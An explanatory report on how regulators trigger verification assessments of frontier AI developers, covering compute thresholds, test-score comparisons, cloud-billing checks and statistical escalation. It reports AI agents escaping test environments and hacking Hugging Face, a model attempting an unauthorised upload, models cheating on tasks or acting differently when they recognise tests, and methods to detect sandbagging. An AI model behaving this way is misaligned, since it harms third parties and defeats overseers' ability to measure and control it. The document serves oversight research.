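# Verification assessments of large AI models triggered by evidence of wrongdoing

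## What is a verification assessment triggered by evidence of wrongdoing?

A verification assessment is a detailed examination of a single AI developer, or of one of its models, to establish whether the developer's claims are true and whether it has met its legal duties. The examiners see material that the public does not, such as internal test logs, source code or the model itself. Regulators can order an assessment for several reasons. An assessment triggered by evidence of wrongdoing begins when information the regulator already has, often two figures that should match but do not, suggests that the developer has broken a rule or misled someone. The trigger is the condition, stated in advance, that leads the regulator to open such an assessment or consider opening one.

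A verification assessment triggered by evidence of wrongdoing is the upper of two levels of supervision. At the lower level, every covered developer must run standard tests and provide routine reports and documents, whether or not it is suspected of wrongdoing. In the European Union, these requirements include technical documentation, a public summary of the training material and, for the most powerful models, safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally,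 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Nearly all of this material comes from the developer, and it may be wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot establish whether it is right, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They add that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

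The practice has no settled name in law. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act uses the term "evaluations", which is confusing because the Act also requires developers to run their own model evaluations. Illinois legislators used "audit" for a yearly check that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Brundage and colleagues use "event-triggered reviews", but their triggering events include the release of a new model, which is not wrongdoing.

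### Which models and developers

AI laws single out large models mainly by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its developer has the heaviest duties. The developer may contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

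Illinois sets the threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. Its Act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the full set of duties applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore meet the European presumption but fall outside the Illinois Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audits begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports only a handful of models above 10^26 operations so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

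These thresholds determine which developers must take routine measures. Crossing one brings a developer under supervision but is not in itself a reason to suspect it of wrongdoing.

Training computation is also a standardised measure, meaning that every developer defines and measures it in the same way, so a regulator can compare two values. Without shared counting rules, two honest developers could report different totals for identical models. The European Commission has written such rules. A developer that generates 100 artificial text samples and trains on the best ten, without making the data public, must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out computation used for safety tests or failed experiments.

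### From report to outcome

An invented case with illustrative numbers shows how a regulator would move from the lower level to the upper one. No known AI law sets a numerical trigger of this kind.

1. A developer files a routine report, which includes the result of a standard test of hacking skill: its model solved 20 percent of the tasks.
2. The regulator compares that figure with another. It might use an outside laboratory's result or the developer's previous report; here it runs the test itself and gets 35 percent.
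3. The gap of 15 percentage points is a discrepancy. The regulator has announced a tolerance of 5 points, meaning that it accepts gaps up to that size without further question, so the trigger fires.
4. The regulator sends a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, and asks the developer to explain the gap.
5. The regulator decides whether to escalate. Perhaps the developer shows that its test harness (the software, prompts, tools and settings around the model) allowed one attempt at each task, while the regulator's allowed ten. The regulator repeats the test with one attempt, gets 21 percent and closes the file.
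6. If the explanation fails, the regulator opens a verification assessment, and examiners go through the test logs, question staff and test the model directly.
7. The assessment ends in a finding. The examiners may clear the developer, or the regulator may demand a corrected report or better safeguards, or begin a separate case for a penalty.

Most of the work in this sequence happens before anyone examines the model, and in a well-run system most cases should end at the fifth step.

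Events in Europe in 2026 followed the early part of the same path, but without any numbers. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety and outside testing, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than thirty companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office thus chose these companies because some of their routine documents appeared to be missing. Such requests come before any formal inquiry, according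 to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The next round was narrower. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said both developers had filed incident reports. But the reports gave no overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. As in the invented case, the Commission compared routine reports with outside information, found a discrepancy, and asked for an explanation.

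Press accounts can confuse these stages. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report in mid-October that the AI Office was already investigating the two companies. Three weeks later, Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun.

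### What counts as wrongdoing

People use "wrongdoing" to mean breaching a duty, making a false or misleading statement or, more loosely, building a dangerous model. A regulator has to distinguish between these because they require different evidence and lead to different remedies.

A developer breaches a duty when it fails to do what the law requires. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will, and the Commission may fine it for failing to do so. In Illinois, a large developer is liable if it fails to report a critical safety incident or to follow its own published framework. The evidence of a breach is often that something required, such as a report, is missing.

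A breach involving a false statement is harder to establish. The Illinois General Assembly forbade developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A wrong number alone therefore does not prove a breach. In the invented case above, the regulator would need to know whether the developer had seen a higher score and left it out, which it could not learn by comparing the two percentages. This is one of the main reasons for an assessment with access to internal records.

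A model can be dangerous without any wrongdoing by its developer. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, finds that it can help an amateur break into company networks, reports this to the regulator and applies every safeguard the law requires. The developer has broken no rule and deceived nobody. Calling this wrongdoing would be unfair. It would also be unwise, because developers would have a reason to report milder test results if regulators treated alarming ones as a sign of guilt.

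An examination may still be justified when the developer is not at fault, since the public can be harmed either way. In the EU, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when earlier information is insufficient, and separately to investigate systemic risk, even without a breach. Illinois makes the same distinction in protecting whistleblowers, who may report either that a developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public.

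A regulator can have good grounds to examine a model long before anyone can say whether its developer broke the law. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The harm was plain, but Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act leaves some room for dispute because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

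### How it differs from audits, licences and penalties

A scheduled audit takes place at set intervals. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year, give it unredacted documents and let it report whether the developer has substantially complied. The law firm Cooley describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Such an audit may go as deep as a triggered assessment, but it is routine because every large developer undergoes it, whatever its record.

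In a random audit, the regulator chooses whom to inspect by lot, so being selected does not imply suspicion. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, includes random or routine audits of large data centres to catch developers that train a model with more computation than they have declared. A developer can be selected for a random audit even if its reported figures are consistent, whereas an assessment triggered by discrepancies may never happen if the false figures agree with one another.

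*Certified Safe* is mainly about a licence test, in which the developer must make the case for its model and cannot release it until the regulator is satisfied. In a triggered assessment, the regulator needs a reason to begin, and the model is often already in use.

Any penalty comes later, through a separate decision. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. Once it has sent a developer its preliminary findings, it must allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it must close the proceedings if it finds no grounds for a decision. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that files no yearly disclosure statement or leaves false information in it. Only the Attorney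 General can seek the heavier penalties, such as those for false statements about risk or for unreported incidents, and must sue to do so. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An assessment may supply facts that support such a case or prevent one.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger opens an inquiry but does not prove wrongdoing. Even a large discrepancy can have an innocent cause. For example, the European Commission lets developers estimate training computation by any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold for the heaviest duties, may in good faith have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An inspector who calculated the higher number from hardware records would have found a real discrepancy, even though the developer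 had followed the Commission's rules for estimating.

A trigger works like an airport metal detector. When the detector beeps, an officer searches the passenger without treating the beep as proof of a weapon. If it beeps at a belt buckle, that is a false alarm, and if it fails to beep at a small knife, that is a miss. Making the detector more sensitive catches more knives but causes more false alarms, and making it less sensitive does the opposite. No setting avoids both errors, because some buckles contain more metal than some knives.

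The regulator's tolerance is a setting of this kind. Honest developers will sometimes report scores that differ from the regulator's by several points, because of chance or differences in the test harness, and a dishonest developer may inflate its score by no more than that. A tolerance of 5 points would flag many honest developers, while a tolerance of 15 would miss a developer that cheats carefully. A false alarm uses up examiners' time and exposes an innocent company's secrets to outsiders. A miss leaves a breach in place, and the model involved may be dangerous. Setting the tolerance therefore requires a policy judgment about how to weigh these harms, which can't be reduced to a formula.

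Some breaches would go undetected at any tolerance. Illinois, for example, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report dangers, but retaliation would not affect a developer's test scores. For breaches that do affect the scores, the regulator can reduce missed breaches and false alarms at the same time only by measuring more accurately. If it and the developers used the same test harness, honest discrepancies between their results would shrink, and the regulator could then tighten the tolerance without flagging more innocent developers.

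## Which standardised measures can a regulator compare, and how far can they be trusted?

To find a discrepancy, a regulator needs a second value to compare with the one the developer reported. It can measure the same thing itself, look up the same model's earlier results, look at other developers' results, or find a separate record of the same event. Honest developers can fail any of these comparisons, for reasons that depend on the comparison.

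### Four comparisons

The most direct check is to repeat the developer's measurement. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most published scores for the most advanced models come from the developers' own reports and blog posts, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release. Outside testers also disagree. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for collecting published test results, lists scores from three organisations for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. A regulator that accepts differences of up to 5 points would have to query that gap, even though different test settings could explain all of it.

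A regulator can also compare a model with its earlier versions, because a developer may change a model after release without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that one online model's results on a truthfulness test changed on 33.6 percent of the questions over two months, when ordinary variation between runs would have explained about 2 percent. Developers correct faults and hosting companies replace software, so a change like this isn't a breach. But if the developer's safety report describes the old version, the regulator has a reason to ask for a new report. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers confirm or update their entries in a national register twice a year, which would give the regulator dated statements to check the model against.

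Comparing one developer with its peers is cheap, because the regulator already holds everyone's reports, but it's also the bluntest of these checks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fitted a line to 34 models' scores on two tests, SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in software) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions):

predicted science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

A model that scores 80 percent on coding should score about 87 percent on science. About 95 percent of models fall within 16.2 points of their predicted score, so any science score from 71 to 100 percent would look normal for this model. Its developer could inflate that score to the maximum without standing out. Developers also specialise. Google's models tended to score 5.5 points above the prediction and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it. If every developer follows the same generous practice, a regulator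 can't detect it by comparing them.

In the remaining comparison, the regulator checks one record against another, such as a developer's declared training computation against the bills from the cloud company that rented it the computers. Different people made the two records for different purposes, so a developer would normally need an accomplice to falsify both.

### Five candidate measures

The developer estimates **training computation** from its hardware use or the model's design. This measure has the best common definition of the five because the European Commission has set rules for counting it, although those rules allow an estimate to be off by 30 percent. It is a poor guide to danger because it shows how much computation went into a model rather than what the model can do.

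**Dangerous-capability test scores** measure how well a model performs tasks such as breaking into computer networks. Developers produce most of them, and outside laboratories produce some. The scores have no common definition, so two laboratories can both report a score for hacking skill after using different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts. Developers may also have a reason to understate hacking skill, because a high score may bring extra duties. The regulator should therefore worry more when its own result is higher than the developer's. For mathematics scores, a regulator would instead watch for inflation, because a high score attracts customers.

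**Rates of refusing harmful requests** are easier for outsiders to measure, because anyone with access to the model can send it the requests. But it is hard to decide what counts as a refusal. The eight safety tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied used five different scoring methods, ranging from a program that searches for set phrases to another AI model that judges the whole answer. A model that apologises and then answers might pass under one method and fail under another.

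A higher refusal rate isn't always better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between -0.67 and -0.77. A developer can therefore raise its refusal rate by making its model refuse almost everything that sounds alarming. To catch this, a regulator would have to collect scores on both kinds of test and keep them separate, because in an average a good score on one would partly offset a bad score on the other.

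**Security measures** are the controls that stop outsiders or rogue employees from stealing or altering a model. The developer reports them, usually in words. McKernon and colleagues propose that the register include a description of the developer's security standards. An expert can read such a description, but a regulator can't compare two of them numerically. Counting the controls would not help much, because a developer that rents computers relies on the cloud company for guards, locks and firewalls, while one with its own data centre has to list these itself. A longer list may only show that the developer owns its data centre. A regulator could turn some controls into yes-or-no questions, such as whether copying the model requires two people's approval, and then check the answers against access logs or incident reports.

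**Incident counts** come from developers, and sometimes from victims, journalists and employees. The EU requires reports of "serious incidents" and Illinois of "critical safety incidents". Regulators could also count the same event differently. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator could have recorded one incident, or one for each agent that took part. Developers with far more users tend to report more incidents, as do those that look harder for them. A high count can therefore be a sign of diligence, and a regulator may have more reason to question a very large developer that reports no incidents than one that reports twelve. It is more useful to compare a developer's list with outside reports, which is what led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

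### Cloud records as a check on training computation

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that companies that rent out computing power should check what their customers declare, much as banks check transactions. They designed the scheme around a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the method doesn't depend on it.

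The customer first tells the provider how it will use the computers, for instance to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider then compares this with actual use and flags any inconsistency for investigation. For a first estimate it needs only billing data:

computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time rented × share of top speed achieved

Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, running at 34 percent of their top speed. Few customers rent on that scale, so a provider can ignore nearly all its customers.

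The last term in the formula is the least reliable, because a bill shows how long a customer had the chips but not how fast the chips ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that developers commonly reach about 50 percent of top speed in training. At that rate, the same chips would perform almost 50 percent more operations in the same 90 days. Two people could therefore make honest estimates from the same invoice that differ by that much.

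The bill also covers everything else the customer did with the chips, including failed experiments, small models and answering users' questions, so it gives only an upper limit for any single model. Suppose a developer declares that it used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. If its bills allow for at most 9 × 10^24, it can't have crossed the threshold on that provider's computers. If they allow for 3 × 10^25, it could have, but the bills can't prove it did, because the developer could have spent the difference on other work.

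Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with technical data that many providers already collect. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Answering users' queries produces a different pattern. Researchers have built programs that recognise types of AI work from such data with 95 percent accuracy, but they tested these programs under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if providers report the results to a regulator. Providers normally can't see a customer's code or data, so they can't confirm what a model was trained on or whether a particular safety test took place.

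A determined developer could get around the check by splitting a training run among several providers so that no single bill looks large. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form and to record the rate of use as well as the total. A developer could also own its data centres. Google, for example, is both a developer and a cloud company, so the developer's record and the provider's record would come from the same firm. The proposal would cover computers that a company uses internally, but the company's records still wouldn't be independent.

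Baker and colleagues address this weakness. Their working paper is about agreements between countries that may distrust each other, so they assume that the inspected party might cheat and its hardware might be untrustworthy. They separate two tasks: checking that declarations about the use of computing power are true and that the declared uses follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Cloud bills mainly help to detect undeclared uses in known data centres.

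They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- work by national intelligence agencies.

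Baker and colleagues judge that a cheat could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers do much more work on them. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many employees know of the violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers and interviews are therefore the most practical addition to the bills for a regulator in 2026.

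The paper also adds compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much work a data centre's chips did in total, subtract the work that the declared jobs needed, and ask about the remainder. This method can make an honest developer look suspicious. Suppose the chips were active for 10 million hours, and inspectors calculate that the declared jobs needed only 7 million, assuming that the chips ran at 50 percent of top speed. Three million hours then appear to be missing. But if the developer's software reached only 35 percent, the declared jobs would account for all 10 million hours. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms, and suggest that inspectors assume an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice and help less efficient developers to reach it.

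### How settings change a score

Test scores, unlike power meter readings, do not measure a physical quantity, and they can vary with the software used to run the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published two scores for the same model on the same day. The test consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test harness, which treats all developers' models alike. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A developer could therefore report a score 37 points higher than the one a regulator measured without either having done anything wrong.

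Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. If a regulator asked developers only for "the time horizon", without specifying how to score cheating, they could report at least three different quantities.

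The test itself may also be faulty. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. Broken tasks could make scores hard to compare. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of which reject every answer, including correct ones, and a model solves 56 of the other 70. Using the same answers, one tester divides by 100 and reports 56 percent, while another removes the broken tasks and reports 80 percent.

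Published results often leave out the information that would explain such gaps. *Evaluation Cards* lists 213 results for GPT-5, of which 202 omit the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is), the maximum answer length, or both. If either is missing, a regulator that repeats the test can't be sure it has done so under the same conditions.

Results vary somewhat even when the settings match. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same models the same questions more than once. With one automatic scoring method, a typical model's result changed on 2.8 percent of the questions. With another, which applied a cut-off to each answer's similarity to a reference answer, the figure was 25 percent. The choice of scoring method can make a model look far less stable than it is. Baker and colleagues trace differences between repeated runs to causes such as deliberate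 randomness and rounding errors that depend on the order in which chips add numbers. They argue that testers can remove nearly all of these differences, but only if the developer has recorded the random settings and both sides use compatible software.

Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research on Claude, Anthropic's model, which found internal activity consistent with recognising a test in about 26 percent of the problems in a coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves unusually well whenever it recognises a test, the developer's and the regulator's scores may match and both be misleading. The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect. The paper reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that scores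 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased otherwise.

### Finding a model that holds back

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for signs of this in the model's answers alone. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed for human tests.

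The theory gives each question a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Each model has an ability, θ. The chance of a right answer is then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(-*a*(θ - *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. It rises as ability exceeds difficulty, and rises faster for questions with high discrimination.

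An example with two questions shows how this can expose a strange set of answers. If both questions have discrimination 1.5, a model of ability 0 has a 95 percent chance of getting an easy question (difficulty -2) right and a 5 percent chance with a hard one (difficulty 2). The probability that it passes the easy question and fails the hard one is about 91 percent, while the probability of the reverse is about 0.2 percent. Both patterns score one out of two, so the total score can't distinguish the suspicious second pattern from the first. Over a full test, a person-fit statistic combines all the answers into one number, which is low when the pattern is implausible for a model of that ability.

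The researchers first estimated the properties of 5,255 questions from eight safety tests, using the answers of up to 192 models. They then tried to detect sandbagging on 196 questions from HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests. A refusal counts as the right answer in HarmBench, so a model that withholds help it would normally give looks safer than it is. This raises its estimated "ability", whereas sandbagging usually lowers it.

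Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the cut-off to flag the 10 percent of 171 genuine models with the least plausible patterns, or about 17 models. They call the 10 percent a policy choice because it determines how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine needlessly.

At that setting, the pattern test worked well when a model held back selectively, flagging 90 percent of runs in one version of the experiment and 97 percent in another. But it flagged only 35 percent of runs in which the model held back on every question. A model that holds back by answering more cautiously throughout gives much the same pattern of answers as a model that really is more cautious, so no single answer looks out of place.

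To catch a model that holds back uniformly across a test, the auditor needs to know how it performed before. The researchers gave models a short test of 40 questions and compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. This caught 84 percent of the uniform cases. Both methods together detected between 94 and 97 percent of runs in which the model held back on part or all of the test.

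These results are promising, but the experiment was small, with only about 30 runs for each kind of holding back. Using two tests gives an honest model two chances to set off an alarm, so the combined false-alarm rate may be higher than 10 percent. The comparison with an earlier estimate works only if the earlier behaviour was genuine, and would find nothing if a model had held back in the same way from the start. The models were also following instructions to hold back, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

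To use the pattern test on hacking skill, a regulator would first have to estimate how difficult the hacking questions are from many other models' answers. Even then, a flag would be evidence about the model's behaviour and not the developer's honesty, because a model may hold back without its developer knowing.

### What to fix before comparing

A difference between two values is evidence only once the regulator has ruled out the ordinary reasons values differ when everyone reports honestly. The regulator has to do much of this before anyone takes a measurement, because if it chooses the harness or the scoring rule after seeing the results, it can produce a discrepancy for almost any developer, or explain one away.

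To compare results, a regulator first needs to know the exact version of the model the developer tested, because the two may otherwise test different systems under the same name. What else it needs to know depends on the measure.

| Measure | What the regulator should fix in advance | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Which work counts, how to estimate chip efficiency, and how to add up work across providers | The developer's declaration against bills and hardware records |
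| Dangerous-capability scores | Tasks, harness, number of attempts, time or spending limit, and how to score cheating and broken tasks | The developer's result against the regulator's |
| Refusal rates | Requests, wording, scoring method, and a matching test with harmless requests | The model against its earlier self |
| Security measures | A list of controls with yes-or-no answers, and who is responsible for each | The developer's answers against logs and inspections |
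| Incident counts | What counts as one incident, the reporting period, and the amount of use | The developer's list against outside reports |

A regulator can publish these rules without publishing the questions, which developers might otherwise use for training. It should require developers to keep full records of each test, including every answer, so it can rescore old results if someone later finds a faulty task.

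Even under fixed rules, honest testers will get different scores, so the regulator has to find out how large those differences are. The simplest way is a trial in which the regulator and several developers test the same model under the same rules, more than once, with nothing at stake. If their scores still differ by 4 points, a 4-point gap in a later report is no reason to suspect anyone. The spread of scores in the trial is also the natural starting point for calculating a numerical tolerance.

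## How strong must the evidence be before a regulator escalates?

A discrepancy larger than the tolerance gives a regulator a reason to ask questions. How suspicious the regulator should be depends on how often honest developers produce the same discrepancy. If a certain gap appears in 90 percent of dishonest reports and 80 percent of honest ones, the regulator learns almost nothing by finding it. Statisticians divide the first rate by the second and call the result the likelihood ratio. Here it is about 1.1, and at exactly 1 the gap would not help the regulator distinguish dishonest reports from honest ones.

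### From a signal to a probability

The regulator also has to estimate how common misreporting is before any signal appears. An illustration with invented numbers shows how to combine the two. Suppose that 5 percent of developers misreport, and that a signal, such as a score outside the tolerance, fires for 80 percent of those and for 5 percent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 16. Out of 8,000 reports:

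- 400 are false, and the signal fires for 320 of them;
- 7,600 are honest, and the signal fires for 380 of them.

probability of misreporting, given the signal = 320 / (320 + 380) = 46 percent

Slightly more than half of the flagged developers are innocent, even though the signal is good, because honest developers outnumber dishonest ones by 19 to 1. If the regulator checks all 700 with a second, independent signal of the same quality, that signal flags 256 of the 320 dishonest developers and 19 of the 380 honest ones. The probability that a developer flagged by both signals is dishonest therefore rises to 256 / 275, or 93 percent.

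These results depend heavily on the 5 percent at the start:

| Share of developers that misreport | Probability after one signal | Probability after two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 72 percent |
| 5 percent | 46 percent | 93 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 98 percent |

Nobody knows the true share for AI developers, and so few models exceed the legal thresholds that a regulator would need years to estimate it. The regulator should therefore use a range of starting values and be wary of a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

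False alarms can outnumber correct detections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes an automatic monitor that looks for dangerous hacking requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1 percent of the prompts it flagged were risky. OpenAI chose this balance to miss fewer dangerous requests, but warns that false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of malicious users. A regulator with a small staff would have the same problem.

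### When two signals share a cause

The 93 percent figure assumes that false alarms on the two signals are independent, but often a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other more likely. Suppose a regulator compares a developer's hacking score with its own result and with an outside laboratory's, and both testers allow the model more attempts than the developer did. An honest developer that fails one comparison will probably fail the other for the same reason.

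If the second signal fires for half of the honest developers already flagged, instead of 5 percent, 190 of them remain under suspicion alongside the 256 dishonest ones. The probability that a developer flagged by both signals misreported is then 57 percent, but a regulator that assumed the signals were independent would put it at 93 percent. If the second signal always fires when the first does, the probability stays at 46 percent.

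Reports from people can also be mistaken for independent evidence. If three newspapers rely on the same leaked memo, their stories count as one signal. A regulator should trace each piece of evidence to its origin before combining it with others, and look for pairs that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, such as a test score and a cloud company's bill.

### Six kinds of evidence

The rates at which honest and dishonest AI developers produce each kind of evidence are unknown, so any ranking of them is a judgement.

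An insider's report can raise the probability of a breach more than any other evidence, because employees see records that outsiders don't and usually risk their careers by speaking. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, would rely almost entirely on insiders to catch developers that break their own safety rules, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, because legislators had removed outside audits from the bill. But an insider can be wrong. An employee may not know that another team ran the missing test, may resent a manager, or may describe a danger that breaks no rule. Documents reduce this uncertainty. For example, an internal log with a higher score than the one the developer later published is hard to explain innocently.

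A **numerical discrepancy** is easier to check but has many more innocent causes, including different harnesses, scoring rules and model versions. It deserves more weight if it remains after the regulator has matched these. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the developer, so five unrelated errors that all favour it are more suspicious together than any one of them alone. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, all five would favour it about 3 percent of the time.

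A **serious incident** is strong evidence that safeguards failed and weaker evidence that the developer broke a duty. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even a careful company can fail to guard against an unknown flaw. But the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. If so, such an incident does little to distinguish developers that comply from those that don't, although all of them could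 be in breach.

Regulators should treat incident counts with the same care. California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

The strength of an **outside researcher's finding** varies widely. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, is poor evidence of deception because a developer can disclose such failures and release the model anyway. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak in about ten hours, and that OpenAI's own hired testers had found six that worked on every sample request. A claim that a document is missing is easier to check,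 because anyone can look for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency material. Even with this kind of claim, the researcher may have overlooked the document or misunderstood who must publish it.

A **competitor's complaint** comes from someone who understands the technology and gains if a rival has to spend months answering questions. In October 2026 Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). A regulator should give such a claim little weight until the regulator or a neutral laboratory has repeated the test. A customer has less to gain from a false complaint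 but usually sees only its own use of the model. The problem it reports may come from its own software or from an ordinary update by the developer.

A **late or incomplete answer** is usually the weakest evidence of the six. Honest companies also answer slowly when the question is broad, the records contain other companies' secrets, or nobody kept records. California nevertheless counts OpenAI's answers against it. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint describes them as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated constructively. A failure to answer is stronger evidence when the regulator has asked for something narrow, such as the date and score of every run of one test, which an honest developer with good records could provide in a day. In some legal systems, refusing to answer is itself a breach, whether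 or not the original suspicion is true.

### Weighing the probability against the cost

A probability of 46 percent can be ample for one decision and far too low for another. A regulator should order an assessment when

probability of a breach × harm the assessment would avert > cost of the assessment

An examination takes up the examiners' and the developer's time, risks leaking the developer's secrets, and damages the developer's reputation if it becomes known. An innocent developer bears most of these burdens and gets little in return, so the regulator has to count them even though they don't come out of its own budget.

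An assessment usually averts less harm than a breach could do, because examiners may miss the problem or arrive too late. If a breach would cause harm of 100 and an assessment has an even chance of preventing it, the expected harm averted is 50. If the assessment costs 5 in the same units, the threshold is 5 / 50, or 10 percent.

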